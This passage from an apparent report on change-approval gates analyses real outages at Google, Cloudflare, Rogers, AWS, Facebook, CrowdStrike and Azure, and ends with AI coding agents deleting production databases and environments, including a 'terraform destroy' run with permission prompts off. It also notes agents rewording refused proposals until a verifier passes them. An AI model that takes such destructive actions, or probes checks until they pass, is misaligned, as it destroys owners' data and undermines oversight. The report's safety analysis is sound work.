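When a customer's program sends a request to Google Cloud, a program called Service Control checks the request against policies and quotas, which are limits on how much a customer may use. On 12 June 2025 Service Control crashed in every region, and requests to dozens of Google's products failed.

Google's full report, whose text also appears in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes two changes. On 29 May Google released a version of Service Control with an additional quota check. The new code crashed if a policy contained certain blank fields. On 12 June a policy change with "unintended blank fields" was inserted into the policy tables, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blanks, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google's preliminary report (2025) calls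 the change an "invalid automated quota update" and puts the outage at three hours.

The gates would have had different results for the two changes. Both gates would have accepted the May release because it was an ordinary code release with no errors on its form. It also passed the effect check, Google's region-by-region rollout, because no policy yet existed that would make the new code run. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares this kind of bug to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout.

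There is a good case that Gate A would have stopped the June update, which triggered the outage. A type check can easily catch a blank in a required field, and Google calls the blanks unintended and the update invalid. But whatever wrote the update into Google's tables did not require those fields, so a form copied from it might not have required them either.

The report also leaves out facts that would help settle the matter. Hochstein asks what the update was for, whether a customer had submitted it, and whether it was the first policy change since the May release. If older policies had left these fields blank and the older code had ignored the blanks, a form that required the fields would have rejected good policies until 29 May, and someone would have had to change the form on the same day as the code. If the fields were new, requiring them from the start would have been easy. "Stopped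 by A" is the more likely verdict.

Google promised to make Service Control let requests through if one of its own checks broke, spread global data gradually, and put changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It also promised to stagger restarts, because in its largest regions the restarting programs had overloaded the database they all read from. It did not promise a stricter format for policy data. That would have kept these blanks out, but the bug would have stayed in the code, and a blank arriving by another route could still have triggered it.

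Hochstein doubts Google's claim that a feature flag would have exposed the bug in its test environment, since the same code had run in production for two weeks without failing. He also asks whether a future outage will occur because quota data now spreads slowly, leaving regions with different data.

### Cloudflare, February 2026: a malformed question and 1,100 valid deletions

Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of Internet addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes for them, telling other networks where to send traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, the customer's services become unreachable.

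Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove a prefix. Staff did this by hand, which Cloudflare considered risky, so its engineers wrote a cleanup task to do it automatically. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, print the faulty line together with the code that answered it. The task worked in two steps:

1. It asked the address database for a list of prefixes, adding the flag "pending_delete" but giving the flag no value.
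2. It deleted every prefix on the list it received, along with the settings attached to each.

The code that received the request checked whether the flag's value was empty. Any text would have made it return the prefixes waiting for deletion. Because the value was empty, the code skipped that branch and returned every customer prefix. In Hochstein's reading, the request should have ended in "pending_delete=true".

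The task began at 17:56 UTC. An engineer shut it down 50 minutes later, after Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its customers' 4,306 prefixes. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

The blank flag was in the first step, which only reads a list, so a gate on changes would have no reason to inspect it. A type check there would have rejected the blank, because the flag should be true or false. The gate would inspect the second step, where the operation was "delete prefix", the prefix existed, and the task had permission to delete it. Every deletion was valid on its own, and a proposal to delete a prefix that a customer wanted to keep had the same fields as a proposal to delete one that the customer had given up.

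The gate could also check reads with little delay, but somebody would have to declare the fields of every query an agent can make, and agents read far more often than they write. Alternatively, the deletion form could have a field citing the customer's request. The verifier could then look up the request and reject the deletion of any prefix nobody had asked to remove. This is the same idea as making an agent quote the text it means to replace, and it is also a hindsight rule.

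The standing rule on approvals would not have stopped the task. Cloudflare's engineers had reviewed the code, though they focused on the steps a customer would take. Having a second person approve each deletion would have been impractical in a job meant to remove manual work. The standing cap on removals could have stopped the task, depending on how removals are counted. The table assumes a cap of 5% and a steady 22 deletions a minute.

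| How the cap counts | What it compares with 5% | Prefixes withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Each deletion separately | 1 of 4,306 (0.02%) | About 1,100 |
| A running total | 215 of 4,306, reached after ten minutes | About 215 |
| The whole list before the first deletion | 4,306 of 4,306 (100%) | None |

Only a gate that demands the whole plan first, as Terraform's does, would have prevented the outage. The cleanup task deleted prefixes one after another and never submitted its list to anyone. A running total would have made the outage about a fifth as large, but it would still have affected the customers behind 215 prefixes. The verdict is therefore "stopped by B" for a gate that demands the whole plan, and otherwise "accepted" with less damage.

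The rule on rollback plans would have made the change seem easier to reverse than it was. Most customers could get back online by announcing their prefixes again from Cloudflare's dashboard. For about 300 prefixes, the task had also removed the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Those settings could not be restored from the dashboard, so engineers had to send new configuration to every machine on the network's edge.

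### A stricter schema or a brake on withdrawals

Tuber and Trumic list several repairs, two of which directly concern the deletions. One is a standard schema for the interface, a type check that fixes which values each field may hold so that programs can tell whether a request is properly formed. The other is a circuit breaker, which is close to Gate B's cap and stops changes that happen too fast or too broadly, such as the rapid withdrawal of many prefixes.

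The schema is better for the bug Cloudflare had because it would have rejected the query before the task deleted anything, needs no threshold, and almost never interferes with legitimate work.

The schema does much worse on similar bugs. If the programmer had forgotten the flag altogether, the query would have been a well-formed request for all prefixes. The schema would have had to accept it, because other programs may legitimately need all prefixes. Hochstein at first thought this was what had happened at Cloudflare. He says he has seen queries with an accidentally missing restriction several times in his career, which suggests that this kind of bug is at least as common as the one Cloudflare had.

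The breaker would respond the same way whether the mistake came from a missing flag, an error in the server's code, or a person who pasted in the wrong list. But it needs a threshold, which can be wrong. It might trip unnecessarily when a large customer leaves with hundreds of prefixes, and it might never catch a task that wrongly deletes ten prefixes a day. Like the running total above, it also lets some damage through before it acts.

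Cloudflare plans to reduce that damage by taking snapshots of the address database and releasing them in stages, as it does with software. At the time of the outage, any change to the database went straight to the network. Under the new plan, the breaker will stop the release of a suspicious snapshot. A bad deletion could still spoil the database, but traffic would continue to flow from the last good copy. That makes the breaker partly an effect check. If Cloudflare could have had only one of the two remedies, the breaker would have been the better choice, because the next mistake is unlikely to be another blank flag.

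### Cloudflare, November 2025: a correct permission and an oversized file

Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began with a change that worked as intended. The company scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model relies on a "feature file", a list of the traits used in the scoring. Bots change their tactics quickly, so a database query generates a new file every five minutes and Cloudflare sends it to all the machines on its network.

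At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database's permissions. Users already had indirect access to a set of underlying tables (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made that access explicit so that the database could apply limits to each user separately, and it also let users see descriptions of those tables. A request for this change would have named the correct users, tables and permission.

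The query behind the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. When a second table of that name became visible, the query returned the columns of both. The longer file exceeded a limit of 200 features in the proxy, the program that handles every request to Cloudflare's network, and the proxy crashed instead of rejecting the file. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but also that it normally used about 60 features, which would double to only 120. The file must have more than doubled, or have listed features that the model didn't use.

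Neither gate would have blocked the permission change, which deleted nothing, removed no servers, and was easy to reverse. The change also went out gradually, to one part of the database cluster at a time. But whenever the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, it produced a bad file. Each bad file went to the entire network at once, so the first small stage of the rollout was enough to cause failures worldwide.

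The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. A good file could follow a bad one five minutes later, so the network recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. Their status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and this strengthened their suspicion. They restored most traffic at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

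A gate on the program that publishes the feature file would have done better. If that program had to submit the file as a proposal, a form with a maximum of 200 features would have rejected it, and the outage would count as prevented by Gate A. Cloudflare plans a similar remedy as its first step, checking configuration files generated by its own systems as strictly as user input. But an AI agent asked to tidy up database permissions would have proposed only the permission change. An older program that no agent had touched produced the file, so a gate that examines only agents' proposals would never have received it. The permission change triggered the outage, so the verdict is "accepted".

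### Cloudflare, January 2026: fewer conditions, more routes

On 22 January, an automated tool caused the next outage by deleting nine lines from the export policies on a Cloudflare router in Miami. Routers on the Internet announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and an export policy sets which of these routes are announced to which neighbour. Cloudflare's Miami data centre used to announce addresses for its data centre in Bogotá. After an upgrade it no longer needed to, so the tool removed the list of Bogotá's addresses from nine policies.

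Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, reproduce the change and admit that it "looks innocent at a glance". Each line names the same list, the list exists, and the intention was to stop using it. The trouble lies in what remained. The rule in each policy had two conditions, so it announced only the routes that met both. If *L* is the set of routes on the Bogotá list and *I* is the set of internal routes, the policy announced

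*L* ∩ *I* before the change, and *I* after it.

Deleting a condition from such a rule makes it match more routes. The engineers wanted Miami to announce no routes for Bogotá, which required deleting the whole rule. They deleted only the list, which told the router to announce every internal route.

The router's software also counts as "internal" any route that one Cloudflare router has learned from another, even if the route originally came from a different company. The Miami router therefore announced routes for Meta's addresses to Lumen, one of the companies that connect Cloudflare to the rest of the Internet. Traffic that should not have gone through Miami began to arrive there and congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta. At the peak, the router's filters dropped about 12 gigabits per second. An operator reversed the change after 25 minutes.

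The edited policies were well formed, so they would have passed the type checks. The cap on removals would not have stopped them either, because the harm came from extra announcements, much as extra servers caused the Kinesis outage of 2020.

One of Cloudflare's repairs is an automatic check for "empty or erroneous policy terms" before a change goes live. A check for empty terms alone would have missed this error, because the term still contained the condition "internal". To detect that the remaining condition is too broad, the check needs the complete policy as it will stand after the change, not just the nine deleted lines.

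Cloudflare will also change its policies to block the export of any route that came from a provider or a peer (a network with which it exchanges traffic directly), regardless of their other conditions. This repair requires no judgement about the change, and it would have contained the leak of other companies' routes no matter which line someone deleted.

The verdict is "stopped only by C", though it relies less on hindsight than usual. Herdes and Strickx call the incident very similar to a 2020 Cloudflare outage, so the company had more than five years to write such a rule.

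### Rogers: a deleted filter with a low risk rating

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and Internet companies. On 8 July 2022 more than 12 million of its customers lost service, and many could not call 9-1-1. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) is the independent review requested by Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. It relies mainly on information from Rogers, and the published version blacks out most details of the change ticket, but the ticket's main contents are still clear.

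| Field | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Operation | Delete a policy filter |
| Target | The distribution routers, which connect the network's outer parts to its core |
| Reason | Cleaning up the configuration during phase six of a seven-phase upgrade |
| Time | A maintenance window, with the deletion at 4:43 a.m. |
| Risk | Low |

The distribution routers held a full table of routes to the rest of the Internet. Their standard configuration would have passed all of these routes to the core routers, but the filter prevented this. When Rogers' staff deleted the filter, the entire table flooded into the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes. The outage lasted about 26 hours. The engineers spent around 14 of those hours identifying the cause, partly because they needed the failed network to reach the routers and one another.

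All the values are valid, and the change fell inside a permitted window. Only the first standing rule, on deletions, could apply. If it covers configuration as well as data, a second person had to approve the request, and the published text doesn't show whether anyone did. But an approver who, like the team, considered the filter clutter would have approved it.

Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. Its rating method gave credit for earlier successes, so Rogers rated later phases as medium risk and the sixth as low. With a low rating, staff needed no laboratory test, higher-level approval or additional scrutiny. Xona Partners considers the low rating contrary to industry norms, which treat any change to this type of filter as high risk.

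The success of the first five phases was not good evidence about the sixth, because the phases made different changes and the earlier ones had not tested what happens without the filter. Atlassian's successful trial on 30 sites was misleading for a similar reason. In kanaria007's example, one of the seven rules requires the reliability engineers' approval only for high-risk changes. A verifier that took the risk rating from the form would have found "low" at Rogers, skipped the approval and reported that the rule was met.

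Rogers' most important repair is a limit on how much routing data the core routers accept. It protects them from a flood whatever the cause, and Xona Partners believe it would have prevented the outage. Rogers also replaced its method for rating the risk of changes. The new method would have rated this change as high risk, but Xona Partners caution that such a complex method can only be judged in use.

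Rogers is giving its wireless and wired networks separate cores, so that if one fails, the other keeps working. This is the most expensive repair, costing $286 million according to a Rogers statement on file at Canada's Competition Tribunal, but it does not stop bad changes. In the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the regulator accepted that Rogers had dealt with the cause of the outage.

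A rule limiting how many routes a distribution router may pass to the core would have caught the deletion, if the verifier computed the result for the whole configuration. Such limits were already good industry practice after other companies had made similar mistakes. The verdict is "stopped only by C" because the rule is not one of the five in Gate B, but a careful telephone company could have had such a rule in 2022.

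### What the accepted changes have in common

In the three changes that both gates would have accepted, the permission, the address list and the filter were all what the engineers intended, so a more careful agent would have had no wrong value to correct. The changes caused harm because of how they interacted with parts of the system that the proposals did not mention.

| Outage | What the proposal mentioned | What it did not mention | How the two were related |
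|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Users, tables and a permission | The query that builds the feature file, and the proxy's limit | The query worked only while the tables stayed hidden |
| Cloudflare, January 2026 | The list of Bogotá's addresses | The other condition in the same rule | Without the list, the other condition matched every internal route |
| Rogers, July 2022 | A filter on the distribution routers | The capacity of the core routers | The filter kept the load within that capacity |

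The unmentioned part was sometimes close to the change. In January 2026 it was in the same rule as the deleted line, so a form that included the finished policy would have shown it to the verifier. At Rogers it was in a different set of routers, but the relevant fact about them was a single number that the engineers could have looked up or measured. Each relation can be stated as a one-sentence rule once somebody has noticed it.

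The November outage would have been harder to prevent. To reject the permission change, a verifier would have needed the information that a bot-detection query depended on certain tables staying hidden, and that another program would crash if the query returned too many rows. The engineers who made the change evidently didn't know this, so they could not have written it into a form or a policy.

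## Outages in which a check was in place and the change still passed

So far, this report has used an invented figure of nine in ten for the last term of the formula, the chance that the verifier works and nobody bypasses it. AWS, Facebook, CrowdStrike and Microsoft have each published an account of a major outage in which an automatic check failed to stop the trigger. These four failures aren't enough to measure the real figure, because the companies don't say how many bad changes the same checks had stopped before. But most of the accounts are detailed enough to show how the check failed, and some of these failures become more likely when an agent writes the proposals.

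### DynamoDB, October 2025: a check that went out of date

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs connect to it through endpoints, fixed names that DNS turns into the addresses of load balancers. A region has hundreds of these load balancers, and their capacity keeps changing, so AWS uses two programs to keep the DNS records current. The Planner checks the load balancers' health and capacity and writes a plan, a text file listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one fails.

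This arrangement resembles a propose-verify-execute gate because the Planner can't change DNS, and an Enactor tests each plan before applying it, but the test is narrow. According to AWS, an Enactor checks once, before working through the list of endpoints, that its plan is newer than the one applied previously.

On the night of 19 October 2025 one Enactor fell far behind. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained why in a talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor must hold a lock to update an endpoint, and only one Enactor can hold that lock at a time. The others wait and try again. An Enactor very rarely misses the lock several times in a row, but this one did, and each wait put it further behind. Meanwhile, the Planner had started producing plans much faster than before, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large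 AWS outage?*

The table follows one endpoint. Howard made up the plan numbers 110, 145 and 146 for illustration, and 109 stands for whatever plan came before them.

| Step | What the Enactors did | Plan in use | Plan in use if the write had repeated the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor confirmed that its plan, 110, was newer than 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 2 | It waited for the lock while the others applied later plans | 145 | 145 |
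| 3 | A second Enactor, having applied 145, began deleting very old plans | 145 | 145 |
| 4 | The slow Enactor got the lock and wrote 110 | 110 | 145, because the write fails |
| 5 | The cleanup deleted 110 | None | 145 |
| 6 | A third Enactor tried to apply 146 | None, because the update failed | 146 |

After step 5, DNS queries for the endpoint returned no addresses and no error, so customers could not use it to open new connections to DynamoDB.

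The failure in step 6 had a separate cause. Every update also saved a pointer to the plan it replaced, in case an operator wanted to go back. After the cleanup deleted the plan in use, there was nothing to point to, and the code couldn't handle that. Each update had to both apply the new plan and save the pointer, or do neither, so every later update failed too. Howard thinks the outage would have ended very quickly without this second fault. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and many of their tools assumed a working Enactor. They restored DNS after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the resulting problems in other AWS services lasted until the following afternoon.

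### Why the check belongs in the same step as the write

The Enactor's check was correct when it ran, since plan 110 was newer than 109, but the result was out of date by the time of the write. Checking later would have made such an error less likely but still possible. Kleppmann (2016), in a blog post about locks shared between computers, explains that a program can pause at any point, including between its last check and its write. The network can also delay a write after the program sends it. He mentions an incident at GitHub in which data arrived about 90 seconds late.

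His remedy, which engineers call fencing, is to number the locks and have the storage system reject any write whose lock number is lower than one it has already processed. Suppose one program gets lock 33 and then pauses until its lock expires. A second program gets lock 34 and writes. When the first program's write arrives, the storage system rejects it because it has already processed number 34. The length of the pause doesn't matter, because the storage system compares the numbers where and when the write takes effect. Medworth (2025), in *Leader Election*, illustrates fencing with a serious outage of a Google service "which we thought was doing everything right".

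The Enactors already did something like this for the lock. Each update was a batch of DNS changes that Route 53 applied either completely or not at all, and Howard explains that each batch began by deleting and recreating the lock record. If another Enactor had taken the lock in the meantime, the deletion failed, and so the whole batch failed. The batch included no such test of the plan's age, which AWS checked only at the start.

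One more condition in the batch could also have covered the plan's age. It would have required the endpoint to still be using the plan that the Enactor had compared with its own. At step 4 the endpoint was using plan 145 instead of 109, so the batch would have failed. The Enactor would then have had to compare plan 110 with 145, and would have dropped 110. The count of AWS's events put this outage under "stopped only by C" because none of the five standing rules makes such a comparison.

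Two computer models of the outage support this explanation. Younas (2025) used a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of steps, to search for the sequence that emptied the record. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes another model, whose first version treated the Enactor's work as a single action that nothing could interrupt. The fault could not occur until a later version split that work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it, and cleaning up old ones.

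The cleanup had a similar weakness, because it chose plans by age and evidently didn't check, when it deleted them, that no endpoint was using them. If it had checked, the endpoint would have kept the addresses in plan 110, though some might have been out of date, until another Enactor applied plan 146.

A rule that only newer plans may replace older ones blocks an operator from deliberately returning to an old plan. The operator could reissue the old plan under a new number, which seems like little extra work.

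This type of fault is hard to find by testing. Howard says a test might run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure. After the outage, his team built a formal model of the system with help from Amazon Q, an AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct. The code had drifted from that design in small details over the years, so a model built at the start might not have prevented the outage. Amazon Q then compared the model with the code that was running that night and found the differences that mattered, along with some that were only simplifications in the model. A company that proves its verifier's design correct would still need to compare the code with the model whenever the code changes.

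### Facebook, October 2021: a bug in the audit tool

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, Facebook ran a command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. Facebook (2021) reports that the command instead took down every connection in the backbone. The company had a tool that audits such commands to prevent mistakes like this, but a bug "prevented it from properly stopping the command".

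Almost nothing else about the bug is public. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a Facebook spokesman said the company had nothing further to share. The published sentence leaves open whether the tool misread the command or correctly flagged it but could not block it.

If the tool had worked, an ordinary cap on removals would have been enough to stop the command, because no sensible cap allows all the links to be removed at once. The verifier would still have needed to recognize that a command meant to measure the links would remove them. A typed action offers some protection even if the verifier fails, because the action can't shut down a link if the executor runs "measure capacity" with read-only credentials.

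A second automatic check worked as designed but made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit in small facilities around the world, and each facility stops announcing its addresses if it can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one facility loses its connection, because users then go to another. In this outage they all lost contact at once and stopped announcing their addresses, so the rest of the Internet could no longer find Facebook. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers needed to investigate. They had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. Facebook had never practised losing its backbone, although it regularly ran drills for the loss of a whole region.

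### CrowdStrike, July 2024: 21 fields declared, 20 supplied

CrowdStrike's security software for Windows, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike often sends out new detection rules without changing the sensor's code. A program called the Content Validator checks each file of rules before release.

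CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch that had existed since February. A definitions file declared that one type of rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. On 19 July the company released two new rules of this type, one of which was the first to need the 21st value. The Validator had passed that rule because it checked new rules against the definitions file. The sensors then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

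Until then, every rule had contained a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field. The rules passed a stress test in March, and those released in the spring worked on customers' computers.

CrowdStrike calls the Validator's fault a logic error, but it differs from an ordinary programming bug. The Validator compared the new rules with the declared format and they matched, but that format described the sensor incorrectly. Someone reviewing only the Validator and the definitions file might have found nothing to correct.

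Of the four cases, this one counts most against type checks. A type check should get the number of fields right, but Gate A would have accepted the file because its form would have had 21 fields. CrowdStrike's first repair was a simple check, in the tool that builds the sensor, that the declared number of fields matches the number supplied. The sensor now also checks the length of the list before reading from it, which would have prevented the crash even with the wrong declaration. As a stopgap, the Validator applied a hindsight rule and refused anything except a wildcard in the 21st field.

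Two other repairs are effect checks. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, instead of relying on an initial test of each rule type, and it releases rules in stages. Staged release would have suited this fault well, because a computer crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor an event of the relevant kind. The company's preliminary review, reposted by Publicnow (2024), gives three reasons for releasing the July rules: the testing in March, the success of earlier rules, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

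### Azure Front Door, October 2025: a health check that ended too soon

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's service for delivering websites and applications from more than 200 locations around the world. Customers change their own settings and expect the changes to reach every location within minutes. Microsoft therefore rolled changes out in fast stages, and a protection system let a change advance only while the servers reported good health.

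Azure Front Door failed worldwide for more than eight hours on 29 October 2025. Microsoft first said that a software defect had let deployments "bypass safety validations", as quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025). The later review, reproduced in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), corrects this by explaining that the faulty data went through the checks and passed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
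|---|---|
| 15:35 | Customers' changes produce faulty data |
| 15:36 | The data reaches a pre-production stage, which reports good health |
| 15:39 | The data has reached most sites |
| 15:41 | Servers in the pre-production stage begin to crash |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have spread to all sites |

The customers' changes were valid, but two versions of Microsoft's software had processed them in an order that produced data the servers couldn't handle. Servers crashed about five minutes after receiving the data, while the protection system waited only about one minute between stages. Waiting six minutes at the pre-production stage would have caught the fault, but it would have doubled the time that many ordinary changes took to go live.

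Microsoft keeps a "last known good" copy of customers' settings for emergencies, and the system updates this copy after each successful rollout. Because of the health reports, the system also saved the faulty data to this copy. Engineers had to remove the bad settings by hand, and the servers then took about four and a half hours to reload everything.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains the five-minute delay. A server loaded new settings, reported success, and only then cleared away the old ones, and the bug was in that last step. Microsoft has since made servers finish all of this processing before they report, so faulty data shows up within ten seconds. This is a better fix than a longer wait because it doesn't depend on guessing how late a crash might come. Microsoft also lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes.

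The word "bypass" fits an earlier outage of the same service much better. On 7 October a different defect produced faulty data, which the protection system correctly blocked. On 9 October engineers cleaned up the stuck data by hand, using an operation that bypassed the protection system, and the faulty data spread to more sites. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

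Health checks that pass too early seem hard to eliminate. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 30 September 2026 in which an update restarted network gateways, the devices that connect customers' own networks to Azure. The gateways come in redundant sets, and the update is supposed to restart the next gateway in a set only after the previous one is working again. It counted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routes, so it restarted the next ones too early and left some customers with no working gateway.

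### What each failure means when an agent makes the proposals

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale facts | DynamoDB | Repeat the check in the same step as the write |
| Bug in the verifier | Facebook | Regularly submit changes that the verifier should refuse |
| Wrong model of the system | CrowdStrike, and Azure on 29 October | Run the proposal in the real program before accepting it |
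| Path around the verifier | Azure on 9 October | Send cleanup work through the same checks |

Azure's outage of 29 October is in the third row because the rollout relied on the false assumption that a harmful change would do its harm within a minute. It could also go in the first row, since the healthy status at 15:36 was out of date by 15:41. The failure was also in staged rollout rather than in a rule about the proposal. Gates A and B would have accepted the customers' valid changes, so this outage is a reason to give effect checks less credit, whereas the one on 9 October bears directly on the formula's last term.

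Stale facts are a particular danger for a propose-verify-execute gate, because separating the verifier from the executor creates a delay between the check and the write. Suppose that changes which would invalidate a proposal arrive at random, on average once an hour. If *t* is the delay in hours, the chance that at least one arrives before the write is

1 − e^(−*t*)

With a one-second delay, the chance that a fact has become outdated before execution is about 0.03%. It rises to 8% after five minutes, which an agent might spend on further reading, and to 86% if the proposal waits two hours for a second person's approval. Requiring that approval for deletions therefore makes the verifier's other facts less reliable, unless the executor checks them again. A busy agent adds to the problem because its own earlier changes may invalidate a proposal. Howard says that DynamoDB's fault would never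 have been exposed if the Planner had produced fewer plans, and that most of the new plans were for changes that could have waited.

Repeating the check also works in experiments with agents. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced a conflicting change between the check and the write. They found that 45.5% of writes were unsafe, but none were when the write itself tested the declared conditions.

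If the verifier has a bug, the number of proposals matters more than the delay. Suppose one proposal in 100 breaks a rule and the verifier misses one in 1,000 of those. It then accepts one bad change in every 100,000 proposals. For engineers who submit 20 proposals a day, that is about one bad change every 14 years, but for agents that submit 10,000 a day, it is one every ten days. The last term of the formula, the share of bad changes the verifier stops, is 99.9% in both cases, so it can stay high while the number of outages rises.

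Agents also retry. An agent that rewords a refused proposal until one version passes is in effect searching for bugs in the verifier, even if it wasn't instructed to. A wording that passes once will keep passing until somebody fixes the bug.

When the verifier's model of the system is wrong, more varied proposals are more likely to include a harmful change that it passes. CrowdStrike's mismatch did no harm for five months because everybody filled in the 21st field the same way. Engineers tend to reuse settings that worked before, but an agent may combine fields in ways nobody has tried, so it would probably trigger such a mismatch sooner. As at Rogers, earlier successes are weak evidence that an unusual change will be safe.

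People have more reason to bypass the verifier as refusals accumulate. In the first Azure outage, the block left stuck data that somebody had to remove, and that cleanup led to the bypass. If agents submit 10,000 proposals a day and the gate refuses 1%, there will be 100 refusals a day. Some will leave half-finished work behind, and the people who clear it up will often have wider permissions than the agents. Microsoft now requires any cleanup to go through the same stages and health checks as an ordinary change.

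### Why a fallible check can still be worth having

These failures don't show that the companies would have been better off without the checks. A verifier that works nine times out of ten still prevents nine tenths of the outages a perfect one would. Checks also fail less often when people test them. Microsoft added a process called the Food Taster to each Azure Front Door server. It handles no customer traffic and loads new settings before the live processes do. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Azure Front Door* that they gave it deliberately faulty settings in a January 2026 drill. The Food Taster crashed, as intended, and the system halted the update within about five seconds without affecting any customer traffic. This protection let Microsoft shorten the rollout from about 45 minutes to about 20.

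Adding a check can let more bad changes through if people trust it and drop other precautions. Suppose staged rollout alone stops 80% of bad changes and a verifier alone stops 60%. If they fail independently, the two together stop 92%. But a company that adds the verifier and then drops staged rollout goes from stopping 80% to stopping 60%. The 92% figure is also too high if both checks miss the same errors, as CrowdStrike's Validator and tests did.

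Checks can also do damage by rejecting or removing things that work. In the later hours of the DynamoDB outage, AWS's load balancers ran health checks on new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing working capacity and putting it back until engineers turned off the automatic response. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way, which in effect applies Gate B's cap to the checker. AWS had also designed its customer support site to keep working if a certain account check didn't respond, but the check returned wrong results instead and locked out legitimate users.

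Whether a gate should accept or refuse changes when its verifier breaks depends on how long the system can go without them. Howard still favours separating the Planner from the Enactor, because if the Planner fails, no new plan appears and DNS stays as it was. After the outage, AWS switched off this automation in every region and did not finish deploying the repair until 28 October. DynamoDB could tolerate the pause because AWS adds capacity well before it is needed. Microsoft also blocked changes to Azure Front Door after its outage, until 5 November, but this left customers unable to update their own settings for a week.

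## Outages and data losses caused by AI agents

People, scripts and conventional automation made the harmful changes in the outages discussed so far. AI agents have since caused accidents too, and four of these accidents have a first-hand account from either the owner of the damaged system or the company that ran it. The agents were doing ordinary software work, and no attacker was involved.

| Accident | Agent's task | What the agent did | Access it had | Loss and recovery |
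|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build a web app, with changes frozen at the time | Ran commands that deleted the live database | Production credentials | Records on over 1,200 executives; the owner restored them |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Resolve an issue | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | An engineer's role with too many permissions | A cost-tracking tool failed in one region, reportedly for 13 hours |
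| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Move a website, then remove duplicate resources | Ran "terraform destroy" | The owner's access, with permission prompts off | A course platform and its data; AWS restored the database after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in a test copy | Deleted a storage volume | A token for the whole account | The production database; the hosting company later recovered it |

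### DataTalks.Club: approving a command without its list

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, he describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

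Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the live resources it manages. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about 100 new resources when he expected five or six. He noticed, but he had turned off the permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone, and show him the list first.

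While the agent was cleaning up, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it, which put the course platform's state file in the working folder. It then suggested "terraform destroy" as simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one, and Grigorev agreed.

He approved a sentence that gave a sensible reason for running the command. The reason would have been valid an hour earlier, when the state file listed only duplicates. A fresh plan for the same command would have listed the production database, the network and the load balancers, but he didn't look at one.

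Gate A would have accepted the command. Gate B's rule on deletions is hard to apply because Grigorev works alone. Read strictly, the rule requires approval from someone other than the person directing the agent. But a one-person business would almost certainly let the owner approve, and Grigorev approved the command.

A cap on removals measured against the state file would have blocked the command, which removed everything. But it would also have blocked the cleanup Grigorev intended, which would have removed everything in its own state file, so he would probably have overridden the cap. A cap measured against all the resources in the account could have shown him that the deletion included the live platform.

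The rule on rollback plans would have made little difference. Grigorev had nightly backups and could have named one in a rollback plan, but AWS deleted them along with the database. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and took 24 hours to restore it. The restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

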